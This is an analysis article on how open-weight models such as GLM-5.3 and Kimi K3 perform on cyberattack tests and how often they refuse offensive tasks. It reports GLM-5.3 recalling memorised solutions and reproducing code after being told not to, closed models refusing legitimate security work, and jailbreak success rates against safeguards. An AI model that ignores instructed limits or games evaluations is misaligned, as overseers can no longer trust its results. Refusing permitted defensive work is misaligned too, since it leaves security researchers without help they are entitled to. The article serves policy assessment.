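The institute nearly missed this result. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 because it never submitted anything for grading on 32 of the tasks. The score rose to 8.34 after the institute changed three settings in the software around the model. As with the Gemma models and their controller, the low score reflected the set-up. The institute warns that failing to find a skill under one set of conditions doesn't mean an open model lacks it, since attackers can change the conditions.

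The score may also overstate GLM-5.3's ability. The test runs V8 alone, without the browser's other protections. The flaws are also public, so the model may have seen solutions in training. Irregular found signs of this in a separate test of whether GLM-5.3 could spot flaws planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined.

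Open models are further behind on whole attacks. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leading models. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had earlier tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network that nobody was defending.

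### How often open models refuse

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on the kind of request. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most of the 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. Public jailbreaks did little to change this and tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks without a malicious purpose. The non-profit SaferAI got the same result on its own offensive tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

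| Model | Tester | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 openly malicious requests | Most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 exploit-writing tasks | None |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | Offensive cyber tasks | None |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | 70 short security tasks | A few, mainly in reverse engineering |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Exploit writing and network attacks | Safeguards didn't prevent attempts |
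| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | 13 attack scenarios | None |

Defenders need exploits too, so a model that refuses no exploit tasks isn't necessarily badly trained. Mythos 5 also writes exploits when its cyber classifiers are off. Much of the difference between open and closed models in refusing exploit tasks comes from classifiers like these.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues wrote this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai,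 but the other testers' results support the same conclusion.

CAISI treats its compliance figures as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only what a person could get by prompting the model, not by retraining it.

### Why some researchers moved to local models

In July 2026, several news sites reported that security researchers were switching to models they could run themselves. SecurityLab.ru's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) and OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* are both based on a TechCrunch article of July 23, so they aren't independent reports. Neither includes a count of the researchers who switched.

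Refusals were one reason some people turned to open models. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said that a closed model stopped as soon as it detected a security task. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, argued that such restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models like GLM.

Secrecy was another reason to run models locally. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and sending it to an outside service risks a leak. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, which trades in such flaws, said that his colleagues used leading cloud models mostly for reverse engineering and kept bug-finding and exploit work on local systems. The risk of a leak would remain even if cloud models got better at judging which requests to refuse. Other researchers weren't much bothered by filters, because they used AI only for preparatory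 work and looked for the flaws themselves.

Cisco Talos warns that buying the hardware to run a model locally can take months and that most security teams lack the specialists to operate it. A team can instead rent a service that runs the model of its choice without adding filters. This would probably suit the hospital technician better than buying servers, but she would again be sending her data to another company.

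She would also have to supervise the model herself. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory when Irregular had told it not to. Irregular advises organisations to test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

### Whether refusals only hinder defenders

Talos argues that if attackers can download a capable model that doesn't refuse, safeguards on closed models may burden only the people who obey the rules. Uren (2026) drew a similar conclusion in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. That was premature, because GLM-5.2, then the leading open model, didn't reach the top level on any ExploitBench task.

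The evidence is mixed on whether attackers prefer self-hosted models to hosted ones. Talos asserts that state-backed hackers moved to self-hosted models after providers of closed models banned them, but it gives no example. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers running open models on cloud systems they had broken into. But the hacking group GTG-1002 chose Claude, and Anthropic was still finding many kinds of attackers on its service in August 2026. Anthropic can't see the attackers who went elsewhere, so its cases don't show which choice is more common.

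The usual reply is that safeguards give defenders time to fix flaws. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to defenders. They had it for about five months before GLM-5.3 made broadly similar skills available to everyone. In that time, they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software by Anthropic's early count, and far more by its later one. Someone running GLM-5.3 can't use a flaw that a company fixed in those months against users who installed the fix.

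In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A head start in finding flaws doesn't help against these exploits, because attackers can use the fix itself to locate the flaw. Software makers would need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

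OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models this capable would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that this warning may be overstated, because Kimi K3 had failed to run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20. The argument was fair for Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 later succeeded on seven tasks.

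Those numbers allow a rough estimate of how many exploits the safeguards on the best closed models keep from attackers who use open models. The safeguards kept all 20 of those exploits from an attacker with Kimi K3. They keep at least 13 from an attacker with GLM-5.3, or more if some of the seven that GLM-5.3 wrote are exploits the closed models couldn't write. The figures come from different testers, and newer closed models would raise the total. When GLM-5.3 can write an exploit, refusals and filters on closed models mostly slow defenders down. They still keep the remaining exploits from attackers until an open model can write those too.
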